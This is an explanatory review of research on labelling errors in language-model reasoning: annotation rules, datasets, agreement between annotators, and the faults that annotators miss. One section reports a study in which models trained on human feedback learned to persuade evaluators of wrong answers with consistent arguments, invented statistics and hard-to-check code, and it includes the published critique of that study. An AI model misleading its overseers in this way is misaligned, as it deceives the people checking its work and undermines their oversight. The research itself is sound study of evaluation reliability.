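One problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then writes cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and so turns 208° into −28°. The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but doesn't lead to the correct answer, 152. The dataset marks only the step with the missing minus sign. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correctness of later steps is debatable, since those steps can apply valid rules to a wrong value.

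The models also divided their solutions very unevenly, some into many tiny steps and others into a few dense paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the step boundaries before annotation. Uneven splitting would also distort the share of steps marked faulty, as it does with claims.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam, but they still hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined until three chose the same step. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, which removed about 30% of the material. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the dataset has probably lost many of the solutions whose first fault is hardest to locate.

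### Marking every step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people judge every step under the propagation rule, which counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier mistake. School examiners often give marks for correct working after a mistake, but an Olympiad proof must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) as wrong. The number of separate mistakes could be much smaller. If each faulty solution had only one original mistake and its other wrong steps followed from it, original mistakes would make up less than 11% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

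Pandit and colleagues' annotators also marked steps wrong for lacking support. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. Annotators had the official solutions, and three rounds of review followed the first marking. The process took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

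Other datasets don't automatically mark the steps after an error as faulty. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, marks only the steps where a violation occurs, so an early error does not by itself make unchanged later steps wrong. This makes sense for instructions, since a scientist who corrects a wrong temperature in step 3 may be able to keep the rest.

When a model reasons from documents, annotators can check each step against them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a step as sound if every claim it introduces is either in the documents or validly deduced from them alone. Suppose a model makes up the claim that a film director was born in Lyon. The step "so she was born in France" also fails, because it relies on that claim. If the next step correctly quotes the film's release date, it passes, because it doesn't rely on the made-up claim. Annotators therefore have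 to check whether each step relies on an earlier fault.

### Long traces and withdrawn steps

Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. They try an approach, recheck it, go back and try another. Under the first-error rule, an annotator might stop at an early mistake that the model later corrects.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces on maths, programming, science and general reasoning. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, and the researchers further divided any section of more than 50 steps. The average trace had 16 sections.

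For each section, annotators recorded whether it:

- introduced a new strategy
- helped to reach the right answer
- contained an error
- reflected on earlier work, and whether that reflection was correct

If a section had an error, the annotators gave the number of its first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. This in effect applies the first-error rule to each section separately, so marking continues after an early error. It also makes the section the unit for the fault rate. If the tiling calculation had four sections of five steps each, one faulty section would give a rate of 25%, or 100% if errors inherited by the other three also counted.

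Three graduates in the relevant subject marked each trace, two reviewers checked it, and five other people made spot checks, at an average cost of about $15 per trace. He and colleagues found that about 68% of the reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. They had used automatic checks to pick traces that probably contained errors, so the share of faulty sections in DeltaBench is not typical of these models.

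Researchers differ in how they treat steps that a model later withdraws. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to count as good. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses a model as a judge to separate false claims that the answering model never noticed from those it recognised and corrected. Ruling out possibilities one after another doesn't count as a correction.

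In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in solutions to hard physics questions. Under their rules, a model can try conservation of energy and drop it when it doesn't help without making an error, but misapplying it is an error even if the model later abandons the approach. The researchers settled this rule after a pilot study in which exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement.

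Counting errors in abandoned work can greatly change the fault rate. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which used language models to map how the steps in a trace depend on each other, found that most errors were not used to derive the final answer. In a manual check of these unused errors, it attributes 40% to the model switching strategy, 33% to explicit correction and 10% to the model rejecting an assumption. A count of every false step in these traces would therefore consist largely of errors that did not harm the answer.

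Withdrawn steps can still be informative. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems from AIME, a US maths contest. An isolated correction early in a trace was often compatible with correct reasoning. Traces with wrong answers more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered near the end. Annotators who ignore everything the model takes back would miss this warning sign.

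### Right answers reached by faulty steps

ProcessBench contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with *right* answers, annotators found a faulty step in the following shares:

| Source of the problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 94 of 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% |
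| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 259 of 500 | 51.8% |

The share of right answers that contain a faulty step rises steeply with problem difficulty. On Omni-MATH, it was slightly more than half. These were 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's.

More recently, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. This is much lower than the 51.8% on Omni-MATH, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim as false merely because its proof is missing.

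The 15.6% also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models separately debated all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label, and these decisions determined the final label in 16 of the 24 cases.

Even judging the final answers took some work. The researchers looked closely at 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. They used corrected answers for the questions they kept. With the original answer key, some sound solutions would have been marked wrong.

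In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) report that 11.8% of Qwen3-8B's right answers on the 2026 AIME had reasoning that was not fully correct. The model solved 17 of the 30 problems (56.7%), so this is 2 answers. A model judge assessed the reasoning, though it agreed with a human on 94.6% of a larger set of 400 outputs. Ai and colleagues also found that the model often chose the right option on a multiple-choice science test without fully verifiable reasoning. Right answers are much easier to guess on such tests, so Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions.

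Pham and colleagues report that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. The share of right answers that come from faulty traces is a different figure and can be much smaller. Suppose that 10 of 100 traces are faulty, and that 5 of those and all 90 sound ones reach the right answer. Half of the faulty traces then reach the right answer, but only 5 of the 95 right answers (about 5%) come from faulty traces.

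Errors may also be hardest to catch when the final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct final answer. Giving the models the answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the solution's answer was right. If people behave the same way, giving annotators the answers, as both PRM800K and ProcessBench did, helps least with faulty solutions that reach the right answer.

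### FindTheFlaws

Some researchers write flawed solutions on purpose, because finding natural mistakes in difficult work takes a long time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets with both natural and deliberate flaws. They are meant to test whether a checker can identify what is wrong with a solution, since a checker can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason.

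| Dataset | Material and expert marks | Reliable samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical questions, with experts' descriptions of the errors | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions to hard science questions, and flawed ones written by experts | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed model-written solutions to maths questions | 190 of 190 |
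| Python650 | Model-written arguments for and against proposed programs, with experts' notes | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS | Model-written solutions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with a label for every sentence | 372 of 452 |

People reviewed the flaws that a model had inserted, and experts sometimes improved or rewrote them. A sample counts as reliable if expert annotators verified that the question and its answer choices were unambiguous. The reliable part of CELS has 4,022 individually marked sentences. When Recchia and colleagues used it to test models, they kept only the sentences that a majority of experts had called correct or a majority had called flawed.

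One part of Python650 contains arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but give the wrong reasons and don't identify its actual errors. The rest of FindTheFlaws focuses on mistakes serious enough to produce a wrong conclusion, so it is less useful for studying faults in solutions that reach the right answer. The share of flawed solutions isn't a fault rate for any model, because the researchers chose which questions to include and had many of the flaws created deliberately.

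### Choosing a rule

The first-error rule is best for finding where a failure began. A developer who wants to know why the tiling estimate is too high needs only the mark on step 2, not 18 more on the steps after it. But a solution with five mistakes gets the same single mark as a solution with one, so the natural percentage to report is the share of solutions with any fault, perhaps along with where the first fault tends to occur.

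To count independent mistakes, annotators have to continue past the first one and judge each step as if the results it uses were correct. The tiling calculation then has one mistake, and another in step 14 would make it two. This is the fairest way to compare how often two models make mistakes, but it is difficult when an early mistake changes the problem. After a mistake in a proof, for example, there may be no sensible answer to whether a later step would have been right.

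The propagation rule suits someone who has to rely on the text. A customer who orders tiles from the faulty estimate gains nothing from the correct arithmetic in steps 3 to 20. But if the model corrects itself in step 11, the final cost is right, and the customer can ignore the withdrawn steps. A teacher who plans to hand out the whole calculation can't ignore them, because pupils may copy the wrong part.

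Annotators can also record more than one kind of mark. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a study of models that predict what a program will do, marks both the statement where the reasoning first went wrong and failures of the trace as a whole, such as a miscalculation that carries into later steps. A fuller set of marks would record whether each faulty step is new or inherited, which earlier step it rests on, and whether the model later withdraws it. Researchers could then calculate any of the percentages from the same marks. This would take much longer than stopping at step 2, because annotators would have to trace where every figure in the next 18 steps came from.

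## Can annotators agree on where and why reasoning fails?

Annotators can agree that a piece of reasoning fails but disagree about which step went wrong or what kind of mistake it was. On puzzles with strict rules, they agree almost perfectly about the step. They often agree much less about the kind of mistake, even on problems with a single right answer.

### Puzzles with strict rules

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of puzzle. People marked the solutions to four kinds: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, working out an order from clues, and arithmetic with several operations. The annotators worked from written guidelines and had no special expertise. At least three of them read each solution,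 stopping at the first wrong step. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for tracking objects.

In one solution, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It correctly works out that "phone" comes before "ponderosa", but then gives the full order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". Anyone who compares the two lists will mark this step as faulty, even though the model's final answer has all four words in the right order.

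The high agreement is partly due to the study's design. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous and easy for non-experts to identify. PaLM 2 wrote one step at a time, so annotators didn't have to decide where each step began. The solutions were also short, averaging 5 to 12 steps. Under the first-error rule, annotators didn't have to judge later steps that relied on the mistake. These alphas are a good guide to how well people can agree under nearly ideal conditions, but agreement on a chatbot's legal or medical reasoning could be far lower.

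Annotators can agree almost perfectly and still miss mistakes. Of the 300 arithmetic solutions, 255 had wrong final answers but only 238 had a marked mistake, so at least 17 reached a wrong answer without any step marked as wrong. Some of these answers may have been correct but in an unexpected format, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly. In the rest, most of the annotators probably missed the same mistake.

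### More kinds of mistake

For *ROSCOE* (2022), Golovneva, Chen and colleagues collected 965 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by GPT-3, about maths word problems, short texts and everyday situations. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it contradicted the problem, repeated an earlier step, or drew a conclusion without enough support.

One problem concerns Shelley, who is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish". The question is whether Shelley is likely to be near the Pacific Ocean this weekend. GPT-3 answers no, partly because the market "could be anywhere in the world". An annotator who knows the market is in Seattle will see this is wrong, but could record it as missing general knowledge, a bad inference or a missing step. An annotator who has never heard of the market may see no fault.

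Golovneva and colleagues struggled to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even at an average of more than $30 an hour. They used five experts instead, who took about two and a half minutes per example. Like the crowd workers, the annotators for BIG-Bench Mistake had no special expertise, so the difficulty of the questions probably mattered more than the pay.

People easily agree about arithmetic errors, but the experts found one in only 10 of the 965 examples. They found a missing step in 396, and when a step is missing there is no text to highlight.

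### Six mistakes on an island of liars

Annotators can disagree about the kind of mistake even when a puzzle has strict rules and only one solution. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, introduced TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Two students with experience of annotation trained over several sessions and solved puzzles by hand. They then independently checked 360 responses by Llama 3 models for six kinds of mistake. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 overall, but it varied widely:

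| Mistake | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B, shown worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a statement from the puzzle wrongly | 0.49 | −0.01 | – |
| Ignores the possibility that a statement is a lie | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Misunderstands what knights or knaves do | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Misjudges what follows if a statement is false | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gives a conclusion without justifying it | 0.72 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
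| Contradicts an earlier conclusion | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Mondorf and Plank attribute the two values near zero to how rarely those mistakes occurred. Suppose each student marks 2 of 120 responses for a rare mistake, and they pick different ones. They agree on 116 responses (97%), but kappa is −0.02. If they had one marked response in common, kappa would be 0.49. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that the students couldn't recognise the mistake. But it also means they rarely marked the same responses, so any estimate of how often the mistake occurs is very uncertain.

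Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the 0.40 in the third row, because misunderstandings about truth and lies were typical of Llama 3 8B. The categories may be hard to separate. For example, suppose Pinky, a knave, says "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave". Because this is a lie, at least one half must be false, which leaves three possibilities. If the model immediately concludes that Greeny is a knave, one annotator may correctly say that it misjudged what follows from the lie, and another may correctly say that it gave no justification.

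GPT-4 also labelled the responses. The overall mix of mistakes it marked was similar to the students', but agreement on individual responses was low (kappa = 0.34). A developer could use labels like these to get a rough idea of which mistakes are common, but they aren't reliable enough to explain a particular failure.

### Exam marks

People can agree well on how much credit a solution deserves if they have a detailed marking scheme. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 maths exam problems. A second marker re-marked 50 of them without seeing the first scores and gave 41 (82%) the same score. The average squared difference was 0.18 and no answer's two scores differed by two or more points, so the scores for the other nine must each have differed by one point.

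This result measures agreement on scores, which is easier to reach than agreement on faults. One grader might take off a point for a skipped step and the other for a missing condition, and their scores would still match. Students also wrote the answers, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well people agree on reasoning by language models.

A marking scheme helps partly because it settles how to treat work that follows a mistake. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers where Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human score by at least two points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how severely to penalise an error. Gemini often gave partial credit for later work, while the human graders followed the scheme strictly. Two people without a scheme could easily disagree in the same way, even if they had found the same mistake.

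### Agreeing on the answer but not the cause

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, aimed to measure how often models notice a necessary part of a problem and then drop or misuse it, a failure the study calls "Compositional Collapse". Twelve models answered grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked 2,316 of their responses, 1,546 of which were wrong, for evidence of several kinds of failure.

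Another kind was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right but a later one introduces a mistake that affects the rest. This definition overlaps with that of Collapse. Suppose a taxi charges $2 per kilometre for the first ten kilometres and $1 per kilometre after that. A model calculating the fare for a longer journey mentions the change of price, then uses the $2 rate for the whole distance. This fits Collapse because the model mentioned the change but did not apply it, and it also fits Drift because the model began correctly and then went wrong.

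Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one kind, nearly always these two. The program that turned the evidence into percentages tested for the kinds in a fixed order and labelled each failure with the first match. Collapse made up 76.4% of failures when the program tested for it first, but as little as 26.4% under other orders. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common label for eleven of the twelve models, on the same responses and evidence. Beesetty therefore withdrew the original finding that Collapse was the most common failure.

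Native speakers, one for each language, then read 179 of the responses. They agreed with the model judge on whether the final answer was right in 97.8% of cases (κ = 0.93). The four disagreements all involved text that had been cut off. For the 142 answers that they considered wrong, the reviewers also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

| | Reviewer says yes | Reviewer says no |
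| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge finds Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Model judge finds no Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The reviewers agreed with the model judge on 72 of the 142 responses (51%), compared with 46% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.09. The model judge marked Collapse in 66% of these responses and the reviewers in 37%.

To test whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the same 142 responses without seeing the earlier labels. These reviewers answered "Unclear" for 21. On the remaining 121, the two sets of reviewers agreed 83.5% of the time (κ = 0.66), but neither set agreed with the model judge much more than chance would predict. Counting the unclear responses as "no" instead of leaving them out barely changes the kappa between reviewers (0.65), but counting them as "yes" lowers it to 0.47.

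The instructions turned out to be a large part of the problem. The model judge and the people had received different ones:

- The judge's definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", and the reviewers' definition covered only details it had noticed.
- The judge had to look for evidence of every kind of failure, while reviewers answered one yes-or-no question.
- Only the reviewers saw an example.
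- The judge's instructions put more weight on the reference answer.

When Claude Sonnet 5 received the reviewers' instructions, its agreement with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 responses for which both gave a definite label. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.20. This is strong evidence that the wording of the task matters, but all four differences changed at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

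Some of the disagreement also came from a mistranslated test question. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and 89% of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on Ibrahim's puppies, which changes the answer to 11%, so a model that gave that answer may have reasoned correctly. The model judge found Collapse in 27 of the 32 responses to these translations, while the two sets of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. Without the round of problems that included this one, the judge found Collapse 1.17 times as often as the first reviewers, compared with 1.81 times with it included. They still disagreed about which responses had it (κ = 0.18).

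The study's 22 problems have only eight different structures, all from grade-school maths. Each round had one reviewer per language, so a difference between languages could come from one reviewer's strictness rather than from how the models fail. Beesetty was also the Telugu reviewer in the first round. Both sets of reviewers saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the definition. They answered a yes-or-no question about one kind of failure, and would probably have agreed less if they had to choose among several overlapping causes.

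### Arguments with no agreed conclusion

Unlike these problems, many important arguments have no right answer that people can check. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 texts about subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. People wrote some of the arguments, and language models wrote the rest.

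*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the paper on an earlier version, explains the choice to rate arguments instead of conclusions. People have argued for centuries about whether utilitarianism is true, but supporters and opponents can often agree that a particular objection is serious or that it misses the point.

In one example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because a statement about what someone believes is factual even if the belief is moral. Three raters scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1. Another critic objects that the second premise is partly moral,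 since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. All three raters gave this objection a 1.

The raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The main ones are:

- *Centrality*: how much the original position depends on the claims under attack.
- *Strength*: how far the argument refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: what share of the argument's own statements are true, with more weight on the ones that matter most to it.

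The other scales cover clarity, irrelevant material, whether the argument sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. Separate scales are useful because a low share of false statements doesn't make an argument good. An objection made up entirely of true but trivial points gets full marks for correctness but barely weakens the position. An objection with nine bad points and one that completely refutes the position scores badly for correctness, but the nine bad points don't reduce the objection's strength.

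The collection has 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and at least 782 have only one rating, so most scores depend heavily on one person's judgement. To check that judgement, four to six people independently rated a shared set of 52 arguments, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours. They agreed to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed. By the end, three large disagreements remained, and nearly all the others had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters.

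According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts', multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would reach only about 85, because the human ratings are noisy. This correlation of 0.85 isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.85, because two raters can correlate perfectly without ever giving the same score, for example if one always scores 0.2 lower than the other.

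### What marking single statements would require

The correctness scale is the closest thing in LMCA to a fault rate, and raters' scores on it show how hard it would be to calculate one for arguments like these. One example starts from the claim that a lack of money doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. A critic replies with two people who cannot walk. One was born without legs, and the government removed the other's at birth. The critic says it is counterintuitive to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. Four raters scored this reply 0.34, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 for correctness. If these scores were read as fault rates, between 5% and 66% of the same short argument would be wrong, depending on the rater.

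To mark individual statements, annotators would first have to agree on what the argument says, including its unstated premises. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation were perhaps the largest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. Vague arguments are especially hard to mark, because a generous annotator may read a good point into a sentence that only hints at it.

Annotators would also need a rule for where to put the fault. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an important test. It does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater may see a weak attack on something central, and another a successful attack on something trivial, though both think the argument does little damage. Because this happens so often, Cooper and colleagues don't settle differences in strength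 or centrality separately. They compare only the product of the two, which stays the same either way. Someone who highlights faulty statements can't combine the two, and must mark either the claim about importance or the inference from it.

Background knowledge is another difficulty. One text argues that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic replies that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the child from the selected embryo would otherwise not have existed. Many people find the critic's principle appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Annotators would need to know whether to judge the principle by its initial appeal or by how well it survives those objections.

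Finally, annotators would need a way to mark claims that nobody can settle. LMCA lets raters use their degree of confidence, so someone who thinks a claim is 55% likely to be true counts it as 0.55 correct. With only the labels "sound" and "faulty", two raters who were 55% and 45% confident would give opposite labels despite almost agreeing. Ratings already take 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and argument, and marking every claim and inference would take considerably longer.

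### Does low agreement mean there is no right answer?

Annotators sometimes disagree about why an argument fails because there is no correct answer, but poor instructions, lack of expertise and lack of time can also produce a low kappa. A low kappa alone therefore doesn't show that there is no correct answer.

The evidence is strongest that instructions improve agreement. In Beesetty's study, two people with the same instructions agreed fairly well, and so did the model judge once it had them too. The first set of reviewers had a kappa of only 0.09, which on its own would have made Collapse look like a matter of opinion. The overlap between Collapse and Drift is a separate problem. Both labels can be true of the same response, so annotators who have to choose one may disagree even though neither is wrong. Letting them choose both would remove this conflict without changing their judgments.

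The evidence on expertise is less direct. Golovneva and colleagues switched from crowd workers to experts because the crowd workers' labels were inaccurate, but the experts may also have tried harder. Even Zheng and colleagues' expert annotators needed reference solutions for Olympiad problems. If an annotator can't solve a problem, their disagreement with a colleague about where a solution fails is poor evidence that the error has no definite location.

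Extra time helped in LMCA. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the shared arguments before seeing other people's ratings. Her average distance from the group's final ratings, on a weighted measure that combines the scales, fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Part of this fall is automatic, because the group average includes her final ratings. She could also see ratings by language models, though they seemed to help much less than the second look itself. Many of the large disagreements about correctness arose because raters had misjudged the share of true statements by eye, and discussion usually settled these quickly.

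Only three of the 52 arguments still divided the raters strongly. In one case, they couldn't accept each other's interpretation of the text. In another, they disagreed about whether the original author had already taken the objection into account. A clearer text might have settled both. The third disagreement depended on how compelling they found an intuition. It is the best candidate for a question with no right answer, although one side may have been mistaken. There may well be no exact correct score in the middle of the scale either. Raters who gave an argument 0.4 and 0.6 for strength sometimes found no concrete reason for the gap.

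The raters also agreed closely on the strength of one argument even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, which is hard to explain if raters simply favor arguments for their own side. But they were a few colleagues who shared written rules and discussed their ratings for hours, so they may have agreed because they had developed the same habits, not because their ratings were correct. A better test would use two groups that never meet, each settling its own disagreements. If both reached the same labels, the labels would probably reflect something in the arguments. Agreement within each group would be much weaker evidence of accuracy if the two groups' labels differed widely.

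## Which faults do annotators miss, and can the rate be corrected?

If two annotators both accept a false date, they agree but are both wrong. Measures of agreement such as kappa therefore can't reveal a fault that everybody missed. The annotators probably all missed a fault on some of the puzzles that Tyen and colleagues studied.

To find out what annotators miss, researchers need responses whose faults they already know. They can have more careful people recheck the text, or plant faults in it themselves. They can then calculate the annotators' *sensitivity*, the share of faults they mark, and *specificity*, the share of sound statements they leave unmarked. An annotator with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity misses three in ten faults and wrongly marks two in a hundred sound statements.

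### Faults in assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to check chatbot responses for factual errors and other problems. The prompts were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, and the responses came from five models of the time, including Llama 2 and Falcon. Some prompts also included a style instruction that the workers didn't see, such as to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. The workers' guidelines included a request to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

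The three researchers then carefully labelled a sample of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses with a factual error:

| Style | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found that assertive responses were the least accurate, although the crowd workers' figures make them look the most accurate. Cautious responses probably had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. The two groups also disagreed about which responses misrepresented material in the prompt more often. Crowd workers found this problem in 2.6% of assertive responses and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers found it in 19.3% of assertive responses and 14.6% of cautious ones.

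Complex language did not have this effect. Crowd workers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple responses (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%), while the researchers found rates of 25.0% and 18.6%.

The sample of 300 covered five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses or fewer. The 24.6% figure represents only about 14 responses. The researchers also made the reference labels used to test their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the crowd workers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers in nearly every style. The models are long out of date, but the bias is in the readers, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

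Crowd workers also marked faults that weren't there. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues showed responses in pairs, and in some pairs one response was the same model's answer to a different prompt. Such a response should be no more likely than usual to contain factual errors or contradict itself, and under the guidelines workers were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression of a response and let it influence their other judgements. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators, which might reduce the problem but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

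### When a search program disagrees with the annotators

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. It is a program in which a language model splits a response into claims and checks each one with Google Search. Its verdicts matched the human labels from the biography study by Min and colleagues on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disputed claims and judged SAFE correct on 76 and the annotators correct on 19.

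Min and colleagues' annotators judged claims against Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues used the whole web to settle the disputes, so they may have counted some labels as wrong that were right under the original rule.

SAFE also makes mistakes that a careful person would avoid. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which introduces a rival program, describes two. SAFE rejected the true claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because the short extracts in the search results left out the evidence in several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page. It also accepted the false claim that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards.

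Rechecking only the claims on which the program and the annotators disagree is an efficient way to find annotators' mistakes, because at least one side must be wrong about each claim. But it can't find faults that both missed, because those claims are never rechecked.

### Responses trained to win approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People rate responses, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters miss certain kinds of faults, this training could teach the language model to produce them.

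Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often people accepted a *wrong* output:

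| Task | Before training on feedback | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the readers' sensitivity fell from 59% to 35%. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group was trying less hard. Training had changed the models' outputs. Before it, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. The later programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them.

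*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since challenged these results, reporting major bugs in the training. The code cut each story to a few hundred words, so the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models weren't given the story at all. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general reward model's training with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. The original authors replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that a reward model without the story imitates a person who has no time to read it.

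The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements of people, which Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat. Similar readers with the same time limit missed 41% of one model's wrong answers and 65% of another's, so an annotator's sensitivity measured on one model's text may not apply to another's.

### Planted faults

When researchers plant faults in answers, they know what annotators should find, provided that the planted changes really are faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model damage good responses in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name with a related one, or reversing a logical condition. In one of their examples, the model removed the word "inactive" and the condition around it from a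 command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account.

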